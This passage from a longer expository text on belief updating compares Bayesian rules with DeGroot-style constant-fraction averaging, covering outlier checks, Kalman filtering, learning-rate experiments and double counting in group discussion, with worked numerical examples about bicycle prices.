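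There are two peaks because the Cauchy prior at 100 and the friend with Cauchy noise who said 500 have equal credence, so neither could override the other. If another such friend independently says 500, the friends' total credence is 4 against the prior's 2, and the probability of a price near 500 rises to about 99 per cent. If the two friends had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20, they would have moved a Gaussian prior only to about 233.

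### A check for surprising figures

Before she updates, the woman can check whether the friend's figure is plausible under her own assumptions. In the Gaussian model, the gap has a variance of σ0² + σε², so she should calculate

z = |x − θ0|/√(σ0² + σε²).

If the model is right, z exceeds 2 about 5 per cent of the time and 3 about 0.3 per cent of the time. With standard deviations of 10 and 20, the denominator is 22.4 euros. A figure of 120 gives an unremarkable z of 0.9. Any figure above 167 gives a z above 3 and casts doubt on the model. A figure of 500 gives a z of 18.

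The check is a simple case of a test that the statistician George Box proposed in 1980, which measures how improbable the data are under the prior and the noise model together. *A limit result for the prior predictive applied to checking for prior-data conflict* shows that Box's version is unsuitable for checking the prior when there are several observations. Figures widely scattered around 100 are improbable as a set, even though their average matches her prior exactly. She can avoid this problem by checking only the part of the data that is informative about the unknown quantity, which here is the average. For n independent figures with equal noise, she would replace σε² with σε²/n. If four friends average 145, the denominator is 14.1 and z is 3.2, compared with a z of 2.0 for a single friend who said 145.

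A high z doesn't show which assumption is wrong. *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) distinguishes a wrong sampling model, which here means a wrong model of the friend's errors, from a prior that puts most of its probability on values the data rule out. Enough data can overcome a bad prior, but a wrong sampling model has to be replaced. To help tell which is at fault, the woman could ask an independent dealer for a second figure. One near the friend's would suggest that her prior was wrong, and one near 100 would suggest that the friend had made a mistake.

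When z is above 3, the probability that the model is right depends on how common and how large slips are, so it is not simply 0.3 per cent. Suppose one figure in a hundred is a slip, and slips have a standard deviation of 200 euros. About 74 per cent of slips then give a z above 3, compared with 0.27 per cent of ordinary figures. Since ordinary figures are 99 times as common, about three in four figures with a z above 3 are slips. If she set the limit at 2, only about 15 per cent of the figures she flagged would be slips.

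She also has to decide what to do with a figure that fails. Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, suggested thinking of rejection rules as insurance policies rather than significance tests. The premium is the accuracy she loses when nothing is wrong. Suppose she moves a fifth of the way as usual but treats any gap above 67 euros as if it were 67, so she never moves more than 13.4 euros. If the Gaussian model is correct, this adds about 0.008 to her expected squared error of 80, or a hundredth of one per cent. Ignoring such figures completely adds about 0.6, or less than one per cent. In return, if a friend says 500 by mistake, she moves by 13.4 euros under the first rule and not at all under the second, instead of by 80.

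A low z doesn't guarantee that a small-signal fraction is accurate. In the opening example, the price and the friend's error have a combined variance of 3, so a gap of 2 gives a z of only 1.2, but the small-signal rule still overstates the move by a quarter. If she has reason to think her friend's errors have heavy tails, she should use a rule with a cap from the start rather than wait for a high z.

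### Can the choice of tails explain anything?

If the modeller can choose the tails freely, Bayes' rule can reproduce a constant fraction, a cap, a fading response or a jump to the signal. Including a bias can also produce backfire, and a mixture can produce a band of figures that the listener ignores. An observer who sees someone dismiss a distant opinion can therefore always call it rational by supposing that the person expected wild errors. Martins (2021), in *Agent mental models and Bayesian rules as a tool to create opinion dynamics models*, considers this flexibility an advantage because the models can include any kind of bias, and stresses that using Bayesian rules doesn't mean assuming rationality. That is reasonable if the aim is a convenient description of behaviour, but the same flexibility weakens Chen and Zaman's stronger claim that behaviour usually considered anomalous is fully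 rational.

The choice of tails excludes some behaviour. All nine pairs in Chen and Zaman's table are symmetric and single-peaked, so by Chambers and Healy's theorem the new belief must lie between the old one and the signal. Someone who moves past the signal, or away from it without assuming a bias, doesn't fit any of them. The pairs otherwise cover most of what an observer might see, and an observer who has few very distant signals cannot tell them apart. Chen and Zaman cite de Silva and colleagues' work on sales forecasts both for a response that levels off and for a model in which it fades.

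To answer the objection, a researcher would have to measure the tails before looking at how people update. This is difficult because extreme errors are rare. About 0.3 per cent of Gaussian errors and 1.4 per cent of Laplace errors lie more than three standard deviations from zero. A record of 100 past errors would therefore contain an average of 0.3 such errors if the distribution were Gaussian and 1.4 if it were Laplace, which is too small a difference to tell the two apart. Even 500 errors would give only about 1 and 7. People's sense of their priors may not help much either. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi, writing about clinical trials, point out that people can have substantial prior information about a distribution's centre and spread but only very weak information about its tails, which matter most when the prior and the data conflict.

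An experimenter can avoid the problem by choosing how the errors are distributed. One group could learn from a source with Gaussian errors, and another from a source that is usually very accurate but occasionally very wrong, with the same overall variance. If people adapt to the tails of the error distribution, the two groups should respond differently to a figure far from their current estimate, and the experimenter can predict the difference.

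The experimenter could also ask how confident people are after hearing the figure. With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, both with a standard deviation of 10 euros, any figure should reduce the listener's standard deviation to 7.1 euros. If the noise is instead Laplace with scale 10 euros, a figure that matches her own estimate should reduce it to 6.9, but a very distant one should leave it at 10. A person who discounts the distant figure and still becomes more confident is not following the Laplace model, even if her estimate moves by the amount that model predicts.

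## Updating repeatedly: when the fraction should shrink and when it can stay fixed

In the Gaussian example, the woman moved a fifth of the way towards the first friend's figure. That left her with a variance of 80, so she should move a smaller fraction of the way towards the next figure. If a second friend's errors are just as large and independent of the first friend's, the one-step formula gives 80/(80 + 400), or one sixth. For a third such friend, it gives one seventh.

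### When the truth stays the same

Since precisions add up, hers is 1/σ0² + (n − 1)/σε² after n − 1 signals, and putting the corresponding variance into the one-step formula gives

fraction for the nth signal = 1/(n + k), where k = σε²/σ0².

The constant k is the number of signals that her prior counts for, here 400/100 = 4. If k is 1, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and her belief is a running average in which the prior mean counts as one more signal. If she knows almost nothing beforehand, k is close to zero, so she adopts the first signal as her belief, then moves halfway to the second and a third of the way to the third. Her belief is then a running average of the signals alone.

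Suppose three friends say 120, 90 and 130. Her estimate goes from 100 to 104, then 101.7, then 105.7. The last number is (4 × 100 + 120 + 90 + 130)/7, which is the same whatever order she asks them in. The order shouldn't matter, because the bicycle is the same throughout. But with a constant fraction of 0.2, she would end at 107.0, or at 106.2 if she asked them in the reverse order.

A Bayesian who thinks the truth is fixed therefore doesn't use DeGroot's constant fraction. Chen and Zaman describe such a person as becoming stubborn, but she has a good reason, since after 96 signals her belief already rests on the equivalent of 100 signals. Wang and Chazelle (2016) point out in *Gaussian Learning-Without-Recall in a Dynamic Social Network* that the shrinking weights violate a central assumption of the usual proofs about averaging systems, so they had to find other methods to show that their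 simulated people learn the truth.

### What a constant fraction costs

If she keeps using the same ω, her error after each signal is 1 − ω times her previous error plus ω times the new noise. Let V be the variance of her error in the long run, when it no longer changes from one signal to the next. Then

V = (1 − ω)²V + ω²σε²

and solving for V gives

V = σε² × ω/(2 − ω).

For ω = 0.25, the long-run variance of her error is about 0.14 times the noise variance. Her belief keeps fluctuating around the truth because she still moves a quarter of the way toward each new signal, however many she has heard. She ends up only as accurate as someone who averages (2 − ω)/ω signals, which is seven signals for ω = 0.25 and nine for ω = 0.2.

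The table gives the standard deviation of her error in euros for the bicycle, starting from the same prior.

| Signals heard | Shrinking fraction, 1/(n + 4) | Constant fraction, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.7 |

Over the first five signals, using a constant fraction increases her error very little. After 100, her typical error is more than three times as large as it needs to be. A smaller constant fraction would make her estimate wander less, but she would be slower to correct a bad first guess. With a fraction of 0.05, the long-run variance of her estimate is only 0.026 times that of the noise, but after 20 signals she still has 36 per cent of her original error.

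### When the truth drifts

Old signals should get less weight if the quantity has changed since they arrived. Suppose the woman now deals in bicycles of this type and wants to know the going rate. One sells each month, at a price that differs from the going rate by Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 euros. The going rate follows a random walk, changing each month by an independent Gaussian step with a mean of zero and a variance of τ², here 100.

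The Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to track moving objects, is Bayes' rule for this situation. Let v be her variance after the last sale. By the next sale the going rate has taken another step, so her variance has grown to v + τ², and the one-step formula gives

ω = (v + τ²)/(v + τ² + σε²).

After the sale her variance is (1 − ω)(v + τ²), which equals ωσε². Each sale removes some uncertainty and each month's drift adds some. The fraction settles down when the two balance and v is the same after every sale. Substituting v = ωσε² into the formula and rearranging gives

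ω² = q(1 − ω), where q = τ²/σε²,

and the positive solution is

ω = [√(q² + 4q) − q]/2.

In this example the noise's standard deviation is twice the drift's, so q is 1/4 and ω is 0.39. Her prior variance σ0² has dropped out. It affects the first few fractions but not the one they settle at:

| Prior standard deviation | 1st sale | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 euros | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
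| 50 euros | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Once the fraction has settled, she is using the DeGroot rule. Her belief is a weighted average of past prices, with a weight of 0.39 on the latest and 0.24 on the one before. Each weight is 0.61 times the previous one, so the last five sales carry 92 per cent of the total weight. Her standard deviation stays at √(0.39 × 400), or 12.5 euros, because each sale removes only as much uncertainty as the month's drift adds.

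The fraction is constant only if the signals arrive at regular intervals. If six months pass without a sale, the drift adds 600 to her variance instead of 100, and she should move about 65 per cent of the way to the next price.

### From Friedman's rule to Muth's explanation

According to QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, Milton Friedman proposed in 1956 that consumers forecast their income using an average of past income with exponentially declining weights, which he defended informally as a plausible way to use the past. John Muth (1960), in *Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighted Forecasts*, found that Friedman's rule is the best one if income follows a random walk with added noise. In this model, some shocks to income, such as a promotion, are permanent, while others, such as a one-off bonus, last for only one period. The best forecast is therefore the same for every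 future year, because it is an estimate of the permanent part.

QuantEcon rederives Muth's result using the Kalman filter. In its example, the noise's standard deviation is five times the drift's, and the fraction settles at 0.18.

Chen and Zaman use the same argument to recover DeGroot's constant fraction from Bayesian updating. Their steady-state formula is equivalent to the one above, but σ0 stands for the standard deviation of the drift in that formula and of the prior elsewhere in the paper. Their formula for the fraction at each step also uses the new variance where it should use the old one. For very noisy signals they give the approximation τ/(τ + σε), in the symbols used here. Everything in this case is Gaussian and τ measures how fast the truth moves, although the approximation looks like the formula for two Cauchy distributions. In QuantEcon's example it gives 0.17 instead of 0.18.

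### When the truth jumps

Some quantities stay the same for a long time and then change abruptly, as the going rate might if a manufacturer recalled the model. No constant fraction suits such a quantity. Nassar, Wilson and colleagues (2010), in *An approximately Bayesian delta-rule model explains the dynamics of belief updating*, proposed a simple approximation to Bayes' rule for this case. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* states it as

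fraction = P + (1 − P)u

where P is the probability that a jump has just happened, given the new signal, and u is the fraction that would be right without a jump. After a jump the old belief is worthless, so she should adopt the new figure outright.

Suppose the woman thinks the going rate has a one-in-twenty chance each month of jumping to somewhere between 0 and 300 euros. Her estimate is 100, u is 0.2, and without a jump the gap would have a standard deviation of 22.4 euros. A sale at 120 gives P = 0.014 and a fraction of 0.21. A sale at 180 gives P = 0.86 and a fraction of 0.88, so her estimate rises to about 171.

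With heavy-tailed noise, she would have blamed an error and largely ignored the sale at 180, but here she attributes the surprise to a change in the going rate. She can't tell from one sale which explanation is right, but she usually can after the next one. If that sale is also near 180, the going rate has probably changed.

### Do people adapt their fraction?

Psychologists call the updating fraction the learning rate. In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007) tested whether it rises when the world changes faster. Eighteen people repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct on each trial. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75 per cent of the time. In a changeable phase of 170 trials, the colour more likely to be correct switched every 30 or 40 trials, and was correct 80 per cent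 of the time. Half the participants did the changeable phase first.

People's learning rates were higher in the changeable phase (t(17) = 2.91, p < 0.005), and in both phases the average was within one standard error of the rate that described a Bayesian learner's choices. The Bayesian learner also predicted people's choices better than a constant-rate model did, even when the researchers fitted a separate rate to each person in each phase. But they had to infer these rates from choices, which also depended on how much money each colour offered.

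*Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* reports average learning rates of 0.39 when nothing changed, 0.55 with slow changes and 0.75 with fast ones. The rates rise with the speed of change, as they should, but 0.39 is high for a fixed truth, where the best fraction shrinks towards zero. People may not have realised that nothing was changing, or they may always give new signals some weight, whatever the evidence.

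Nassar and colleagues studied individual updates by having participants predict numbers from a noisy source whose average occasionally jumped. The influence of a new number depended on how surprising it was and how many similar numbers the person had already seen, as the approximate Bayesian rule predicts. People differed considerably, and Nassar and colleagues explained the differences by assuming in their model that some people expected jumps more often than others.

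All this evidence concerns change, but the best fraction also depends on the noise. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation*, stress that the two are hard to tell apart. Signals vary more both when the truth drifts and when the source is noisy, but the fraction should be larger with more drift and smaller with more noise. An experiment that varies only the rate of change cannot show whether people distinguish drift from noise.

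Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, varied both in a setting close to the Kalman filter's. Online, 2,532 people moved a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird moved between drops, and wind blew the bags off course. Each of the four blocks combined a slow or fast bird with weak or strong wind. Within each block, Fang and Piray regressed the bucket's movement on the gap between the last bag and the bucket, so the slope is the fraction. The fraction rose when the bird moved faster (t = 10.72) and fell when the wind was stronger (t = −22.06).

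Individuals differed widely around this average. Fang and Piray classified 526 people as responding clearly and correctly to both sources of uncertainty. Another 349 raised their fraction when the wind got stronger, as if they mistook noise for movement, and 315 lowered it when the bird moved faster. Most of the others fell between the cut-offs. The classification uses only four blocks per person, so some of the reversals are probably measurement error.

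Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, found a weaker response to noise. Seventy people chose between two shapes whose wins and losses varied from trial to trial. Their learning rates rose with the rate of change, but noise had no overall effect (p = 0.43). When the underlying amounts changed little, more noise raised the learning rate. An ideal Bayesian learner in the same task lowered its rate when noise increased. Its behaviour resembled people's only after the researchers made its estimates of noise and change much coarser, so that it mistook some of the noise for change.

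The results may differ because the tasks did. Fang and Piray told people about the bird and the wind and asked for a prediction every time. Pulcu and Browning deliberately gave noisy blocks and changeable blocks a similar range of amounts, so people could tell them apart only by the order of the amounts. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* notes that even the effect of change varies, with some experiments finding lower learning rates in more changeable settings.

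Malmendier and Nagel (2016), in *Learning from Inflation Experiences*, studied 57 years of answers to the Michigan survey of American consumers. They proposed that people learn about inflation mainly from what they have lived through, so a surprise is a larger share of a young person's experience than of an old person's. As this predicts, young people in the survey revised their expectations more strongly than older people did.

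This follows the pattern of the 1/(n + k) rule, with age in place of the number of signals, although inflation is not a fixed quantity. A person whose fraction keeps shrinking will be slow to notice a lasting change late in life. The population as a whole need not become slower, because young people with large fractions keep replacing old people with small ones. If the mix of ages is stable, the average fraction can stay constant while each person's fraction shrinks.

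### Choosing a fraction in practice

The woman should first ask whether the quantity can change between signals. The hammer price of one bicycle at one auction can't change, so as she hears several friends' estimates of it, the fraction should shrink as 1/(n + k). The going rate for bicycles can change, so the fraction can stay fixed when she is estimating that.

If she isn't sure, a record of past signals helps. Noise affects the difference between two prices equally however far apart in time they are, while drift accumulates. The average squared difference between prices m months apart is therefore

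mτ² + 2σε².

Suppose the average squared difference is 900 for prices one month apart and 2,000 for prices twelve months apart. The extra eleven months add 1,100, so τ² is 100, and σε² is (900 − 100)/2 = 400. The ratio q is 1/4 and the constant fraction is 0.39. If the two averages had been about equal, she would have had no evidence of drift and could have used the shrinking fraction. She needs several years of prices because a few unusual sales can change the averages a lot.

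She can also plot the prices, where a few large steps would suggest jumps instead of a steady drift. If prices tend to return to a usual level, she should move her estimate part of the way back to that level between sales, which the DeGroot rule doesn't do.

Afterwards she can check her choice against her forecast errors, which are the gaps between each new price and her estimate just before it. With the right fraction, one gap tells her nothing about the next. If her fraction is too small, her estimate lags behind the going rate and the gaps tend to have the same sign several times in a row. If it is too large, she chases the noise, and a gap in one direction tends to precede a gap in the other. For the drifting going rate, different constant fractions have these long-run results:

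| Fraction | Typical error in her estimate, euros | Correlation between successive gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.2 | +0.48 |
| 0.2 | 14.9 | +0.25 |
| 0.39 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 13.8 | −0.18 |
| 0.8 | 16.5 | −0.32 |
| 1 | 20.0 | −0.44 |

The worst mistake is to use the shrinking fraction when the truth drifts. Her estimate then approaches the average of all past prices while the going rate drifts away from it. After 100 months her typical error would be about 58 euros, and her estimate would stay too high or too low for long stretches.

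The opposite mistake, using a constant fraction when the truth is fixed, is less harmful but harder to detect. The correlation between successive gaps is then −ω/2, which is only −0.1 for a fraction of 0.2. In a record of 100 gaps, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.2 in either direction, so she would need about 400 gaps to detect it reliably. The correlation of 0.48 in the first row of the table would usually be noticeable after about 20 gaps.

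## Averaging within a group: choosing weights and avoiding double counting

The woman's three friends in the last section made independent errors and never discussed their estimates. In most groups people do discuss them, so one friend's estimate may already be partly based on another's, or on hers. DeGroot's full model describes such a group. The first round of averaging can be exactly Bayesian, but later rounds usually count some of the evidence again.

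### The weight matrix

In a group of n people, let Tij be the weight that person i gives to person j's opinion. These weights form a matrix T, a square table in which row i shows how person i divides her attention, including the share she keeps for her own opinion. No weight is negative, and each row adds up to one. If the column p(t) lists everyone's opinions after t rounds, then

p(t) = T p(t − 1), and therefore p(t) = Tᵗ p(0).

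When the woman and one friend revised together, starting from 100 and 120, her row was (0.75, 0.25) and the friend's was (0.1, 0.9). The first round moved their estimates to 105 and 118, and a second moves them to 108.25 and 116.7. Each round shrinks the gap to 65 per cent of its previous size, and both estimates approach about 114.3.

Suppose that everyone's opinion can reach everyone else, directly or through other people. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, state that repeated averaging then brings the group to a consensus from any starting point if and only if the lengths of its loops of listening have no common divisor greater than one. Two people who each adopt the other's last opinion form a single loop of length two, so they swap opinions forever. If either keeps some weight on her own opinion, that adds a loop of length one and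 they converge.

A group can converge even if nobody gives weight to their own last opinion. Suppose the first of three people splits her weight equally between the other two, the second copies the first, and the third copies the second. This group converges because it has one loop of length two and another of length three.

The consensus is a weighted average of the opinions people started with. Golub and Jackson call person j's weight in it her influence, sj. One round of averaging doesn't change where the group will end up, so the influences must give the same answer before and after it. That requires

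sj = s1T1j + s2T2j + … + snTnj

for every j, with the influences adding up to one. A person is therefore influential if influential people listen to her, which is also the idea behind Google's PageRank. For the woman and her friend the equation is s1 = 0.75s1 + 0.1s2, so the friend has 2.5 times her influence. Their shares are 2/7 and 5/7, and (2/7) × 100 + (5/7) × 120 is 114.3.

If listening is always mutual and everyone divides her attention equally, a person's influence is proportional to the number of people she listens to, counting herself.

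### Weights for the first round

DeGroot's model leaves the choice of weights open, but Bayes' rule determines them for a single round of averaging. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) assumed that each person's first opinion is the true value plus independent noise. Golub and Jackson explain that if the noise is Gaussian, each person should weight every opinion she hears, including her own, by its share of the total precision.

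The woman's own estimate has a precision of 0.01, and each friend's has a precision of 0.0025. If she hears two friends at once, the total precision is 0.015, so she should give her own estimate a weight of 2/3 and each friend's a weight of 1/6. If the friends' figures are 120 and 90, her estimate moves from 100 to 101.7, the same result as when she heard the two figures one after the other.

Each person relies on her own estimates of the precisions, so two people can reasonably give the same friend different weights. Before reusing those weights in the second round, they need to check what information the new figures contain.

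### Three people in a line

Suppose A, B and C are estimating tomorrow's temperature in degrees Celsius. Their first estimates are 0, 12 and 0, all equally precise and independent, and they know nothing else. The best pooled estimate is the plain average, 4. They sit in a line, so A and C each hear only B, while B hears both of them. Everyone gives equal weight to each opinion she hears, including her own:

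| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| C | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Repeating these weights gives the following opinions:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.33 | 5 |
| 3 | 5.17 | 5.11 | 5.17 |
| Long run | 5.14 | 5.14 | 5.14 |

After one round B holds the right answer, but she moves away from it in the next round because she averages in A's 6 and C's 6. Each 6 is the average of 0 and 12, two numbers B has already used, so she counts her own 12 again. In the long run the influences of A, B and C are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, so the group settles on 36/7, about 5.14.

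DeMarzo and colleagues call this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias". It gives well-connected people more influence than their accuracy justifies. B's evidence is no better than A's or C's, but her signal gets 1.5 times the weight of theirs because she has more connections.

The bias can also make people overconfident. Suppose that in the second round B treats every figure as new evidence. Her own figure is based on three signals, and A's and C's are based on two each, so she would think her new estimate was as precise as one based on seven signals, when the group has only three.

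If A, B and C were instead Bayesians who knew the seating plan, B would stop listening after the first round. A and C would realise that B had heard everybody and adopt her figure of 4 in the second round. According to *Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions* (Rahimian and Jadbabaie, 2016), Mossel and Tamuz proved that Gaussian learners who know the whole network always reach, in a limited number of rounds, the answer that a person with access to every signal would give.

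Constant weights reach the same answer in some groups. DeMarzo and colleagues proved that, for equally precise signals, this happens exactly when the columns of the matrix also add up to one, so that everyone receives as much total weight as she gives. In the line, B's column adds up to 4/3 and the other two to 5/6, so the condition fails. If A and C could also hear each other, all the weights would be 1/3 and everyone would hold 4 after one round.

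The easiest way to avoid double counting is to pass on original estimates instead of revised ones. If each person writes down her first figure before the discussion, everyone can average those figures once and stop. Rahimian and Jadbabaie cite similar advice from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who recommends collecting each person's judgement confidentially before any public discussion. If a discussion has already begun, asking people what they thought before they talked to anyone is more useful than asking what they think now.

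### Correlated errors

Repetition is one of several reasons why two people's errors can be related. They may have read the same price list or trained with the same dealer. Let c be the covariance of the woman's error and her friend's, meaning the average product of the two errors when neither is biased. If she moves a fraction w of the way, her expected squared error is

(1 − w)²σ0² + w²σε² + 2w(1 − w)c.

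The last term was zero when the errors were independent. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best fraction:

ω = (σ0² − c)/(σ0² + σε² − 2c).

The denominator is the variance of the gap between their figures. If the errors are jointly Gaussian and she has no other information, this fraction is also what Bayes' rule gives. For variances of 100 and 400 and a friend who says 120, it has these effects:

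| Covariance c | Best fraction | New belief | Expected squared error | Error if she uses 0.2 anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 104 | 80 | 80 |
| 50 | 0.125 | 102.5 | 93.75 | 96 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 112 |
| 150 | −0.25 | 95 | 87.5 | 128 |

If the covariance is 100, she should give the friend's estimate no weight, because the friend's error then behaves like her own error plus independent noise with a variance of 300. This would happen if the friend had overheard her estimate and remembered it inaccurately.

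With a covariance of 150, the best fraction is negative, so she should lower her estimate when her friend names a higher figure. This can happen if both use an outdated price list and the friend relies on it more heavily. A high figure from the friend then suggests that the list is too high, so her own estimate probably is too. She should be cautious about acting on this, because covariances are hard to measure. Even after 20 auctions in which she measured both errors against the final price, her estimate of a covariance that is really zero would typically be off by about 45, which is enough to confuse the first two rows of the table.

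The same formula solves the problem of the three people in a line. Suppose each first estimate has a variance of 6. After one round, B's error has a variance of 2, A's has a variance of 3, and their covariance is 2. The best fraction for B to place on A's figure is (2 − 2)/(2 + 3 − 4) = 0, so she should ignore it. The best fraction for A to place on B's figure is (3 − 2)/(3 + 2 − 4) = 1, so she should adopt it.

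When two people are equally accurate, the formula always gives one half, whatever the covariance. Correlation then doesn't affect how far to move, only how much accuracy they gain by it. In a group of n people whose errors all have variance σ² and covariance c with one another, the plain average has an error variance of

c + (σ² − c)/n.

If ten friends' estimates each have an error variance of 400 and every pair of errors has a covariance of 100, the average of their estimates has an error variance of 130. With a thousand such friends, the variance would still be just above 100, because averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares.

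### Defences of repeated averaging

Rahimian and Jadbabaie attribute the constant weights to habit. When people first hear one another's estimates, they apply Bayes' rule. After that they reuse the resulting formula without asking whether the new estimates are still independent. This explains how a sensible first step could lead to DeGroot's model, but Rahimian and Jadbabaie don't claim that the later steps are rational.

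Even the first step is an average only under certain conditions. One is that people start with practically no prior information apart from their signals. Suppose that the woman and her friend both read a guide price of 100, then each inspect the bicycle, and that the guide and the two inspections are equally precise. Her inspection suggests 100 and the friend's suggests 120, so she reports 100 and the friend reports 110. The three sources average 106.7, but a plain average of the two reports is 105, because it includes the guide price twice. The correct rule is

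(2/3) × 100 + (2/3) × 110 − (1/3) × 100 = 106.7.

The weights on the two reports add up to 4/3, and the last term removes the second copy of the guide price. If both of them kept using this rule, their estimates would rise to 108.9, then 111.9, and so on without limit, because each would keep treating the other's figure as the result of a fresh inspection. Rahimian and Jadbabaie associate this kind of unbounded growth with groups whose discussions lead them to extreme positions.

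Their other condition, which they call balanced likelihoods, concerns the signals. In a group where everyone's opinion can reach everyone else, it only requires that all members estimate the same quantity. It fails if one person estimates sales per day and another estimates sales per week, but it holds for Gaussian signals of very unequal precision. The condition is therefore milder than they suggest when they describe it as a requirement that neighbours have similar powers of observation and conclude that DeGroot's model is fragile. The assumptions of vague priors and independent later reports are much harder to defend.

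Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2015), in *Foundations of non-Bayesian Social Learning*, asked which rules people could use to update their beliefs if they were Bayesian except for imperfect recall. People with imperfect recall treat their neighbours' current beliefs as a full summary of what those neighbours know and ignore how those beliefs formed. The paper proved that, for beliefs about a finite set of possibilities and given three further requirements that Bayesian learners normally meet, such people must combine probabilities by multiplying them, each raised to some power. DeGroot's averaging of probabilities departs from Bayes' rule in two ways, because it assumes imperfect recall and also breaks one of those three requirements.

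This criticism applies to averaging whole distributions but needn't apply to averaging estimates. Suppose B hears two Gaussian beliefs with the same variance as her own, raises all three densities to the power 1/3 and multiplies them. The result is a Gaussian with the same variance, and its mean is the plain average of the three means. If she uses the same weights in every round, her estimates follow DeGroot's rule exactly. If she thought the three beliefs rested on independent evidence, she would raise each density to the power one, and her variance would fall to a third of its previous value. The smaller powers keep her from becoming more certain each time she hears the same evidence again.

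Molavi and colleagues also show that people who receive a fresh private signal in every period eventually learn the truth under either rule if two conditions hold. Anyone whose neighbours all agree must adopt the shared belief, and the signals taken together must be informative enough to tell the possibilities apart. Because new evidence keeps arriving and every piece ends up with a weight of roughly the same order, a few overcounted early signals don't matter in the end.

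*Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) extended this to groups in which people combine opinions in different ways and change their methods over time. Under certain conditions they still learn the truth, as long as the network stays fixed. No method of combining opinions lets them learn faster than their signals allow, and with some methods a single uninformed member can severely slow everyone's learning. These results don't help A, B and C, who each receive only one signal.

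### Large groups

Golub and Jackson's defence works when each person has only one signal, but it needs a large group. They call a growing society wise if its consensus gets arbitrarily close to the truth, and prove that this happens if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero. The signals must be independent and right on average, but needn't be Gaussian.

When every signal has the same variance σ², the variance of the consensus is σ² times the sum of the squared influences. Since the influences add up to one, the sum of their squares can't exceed the largest influence, so if the largest influence vanishes as the group grows, the variance does too. But if one person keeps an influence of one third however large the group becomes, the variance of the consensus never falls below σ²/9.

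One popular member can make a group's consensus much less accurate. Suppose 100 people each listen to themselves and a blogger, and the blogger listens to herself and all of them. Each person gives equal weight to everyone they listen to, including themselves. The blogger's influence on the consensus is then 101/301, or about a third. The consensus is only as accurate as a plain average of eight or nine signals, although the group has 101.

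Popularity is the only obstacle to accuracy when listening is mutual and everybody weights their sources equally. In other networks, a small group can mislead society if everyone outside the group gives it some minimum share of attention, even indirectly. Fast agreement doesn't imply accuracy. If everybody adopts one person's opinion, they agree after a single round, but their shared opinion is only as accurate as that person's was.

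A wise society can still waste information. If half of its members have three times as much influence as the other half, a group of 1,000 is only as accurate as a plain average of 800 signals. This hardly matters in a group so large that the error is tiny with either weighting, but a committee of ten would be only as accurate as a plain average of eight signals.

The result also assumes that people hear one another correctly. Banerjee and Compte (2020), in *Information Aggregation under (not so) Naive Learning*, show that if every exchange adds a little noise, the variance of opinions under DeGroot's rule grows without bound. Suppose two people each move halfway towards what they hear in every round, and each mishears the other by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 euros. The average of their opinions then moves by a small random amount every round, with no tendency to return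 to its starting point. After 200 rounds it has typically drifted 10 euros.

Banerjee and Compte therefore prefer a rule that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen proposed:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × [m × first signal + (1 − m) × what she hears]

When m is zero, this is DeGroot's rule. When m is positive, a person keeps returning to her own first signal. This looks odd from a Bayesian point of view, because her old belief already contains that signal, but it stops the drift. One such person is enough to keep everyone's variance finite, though if she is the only one, the others' first signals eventually lose all influence. A drawback of the rule is that people never fully agree. Banerjee and Compte also find that people who choose m for their own benefit set it too low for the good of the group, because they rely on others to supply the independent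 evidence.

One Bayesian remedy for double counting is to stop listening once there is nothing new to hear. Two people can do this easily, but in a large network it is hard to know when to stop, because a neighbour may still be passing on news from people further away. A lost message can also disrupt the whole plan.

*The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2026) shows that noise can prevent even perfect Bayesians from learning the truth. In the model, people relay a yes-or-no message along a chain, and each relay may reverse it. If each relay has a 10 per cent chance of reversing the message, it is correct only about 55 per cent of the time after ten relays. Someone who knows the error rates exactly can still learn the truth by listening to enough separate chains. But if she is even slightly unsure whether "yes" turns into "no" more often than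 the reverse, she can't learn the truth for certain from any number of chains, and she learns nothing from very long ones. A majority of "yes" messages might mean that the answer is yes, or only that "no" turns into "yes" more often than the reverse.

### Experiments on small networks

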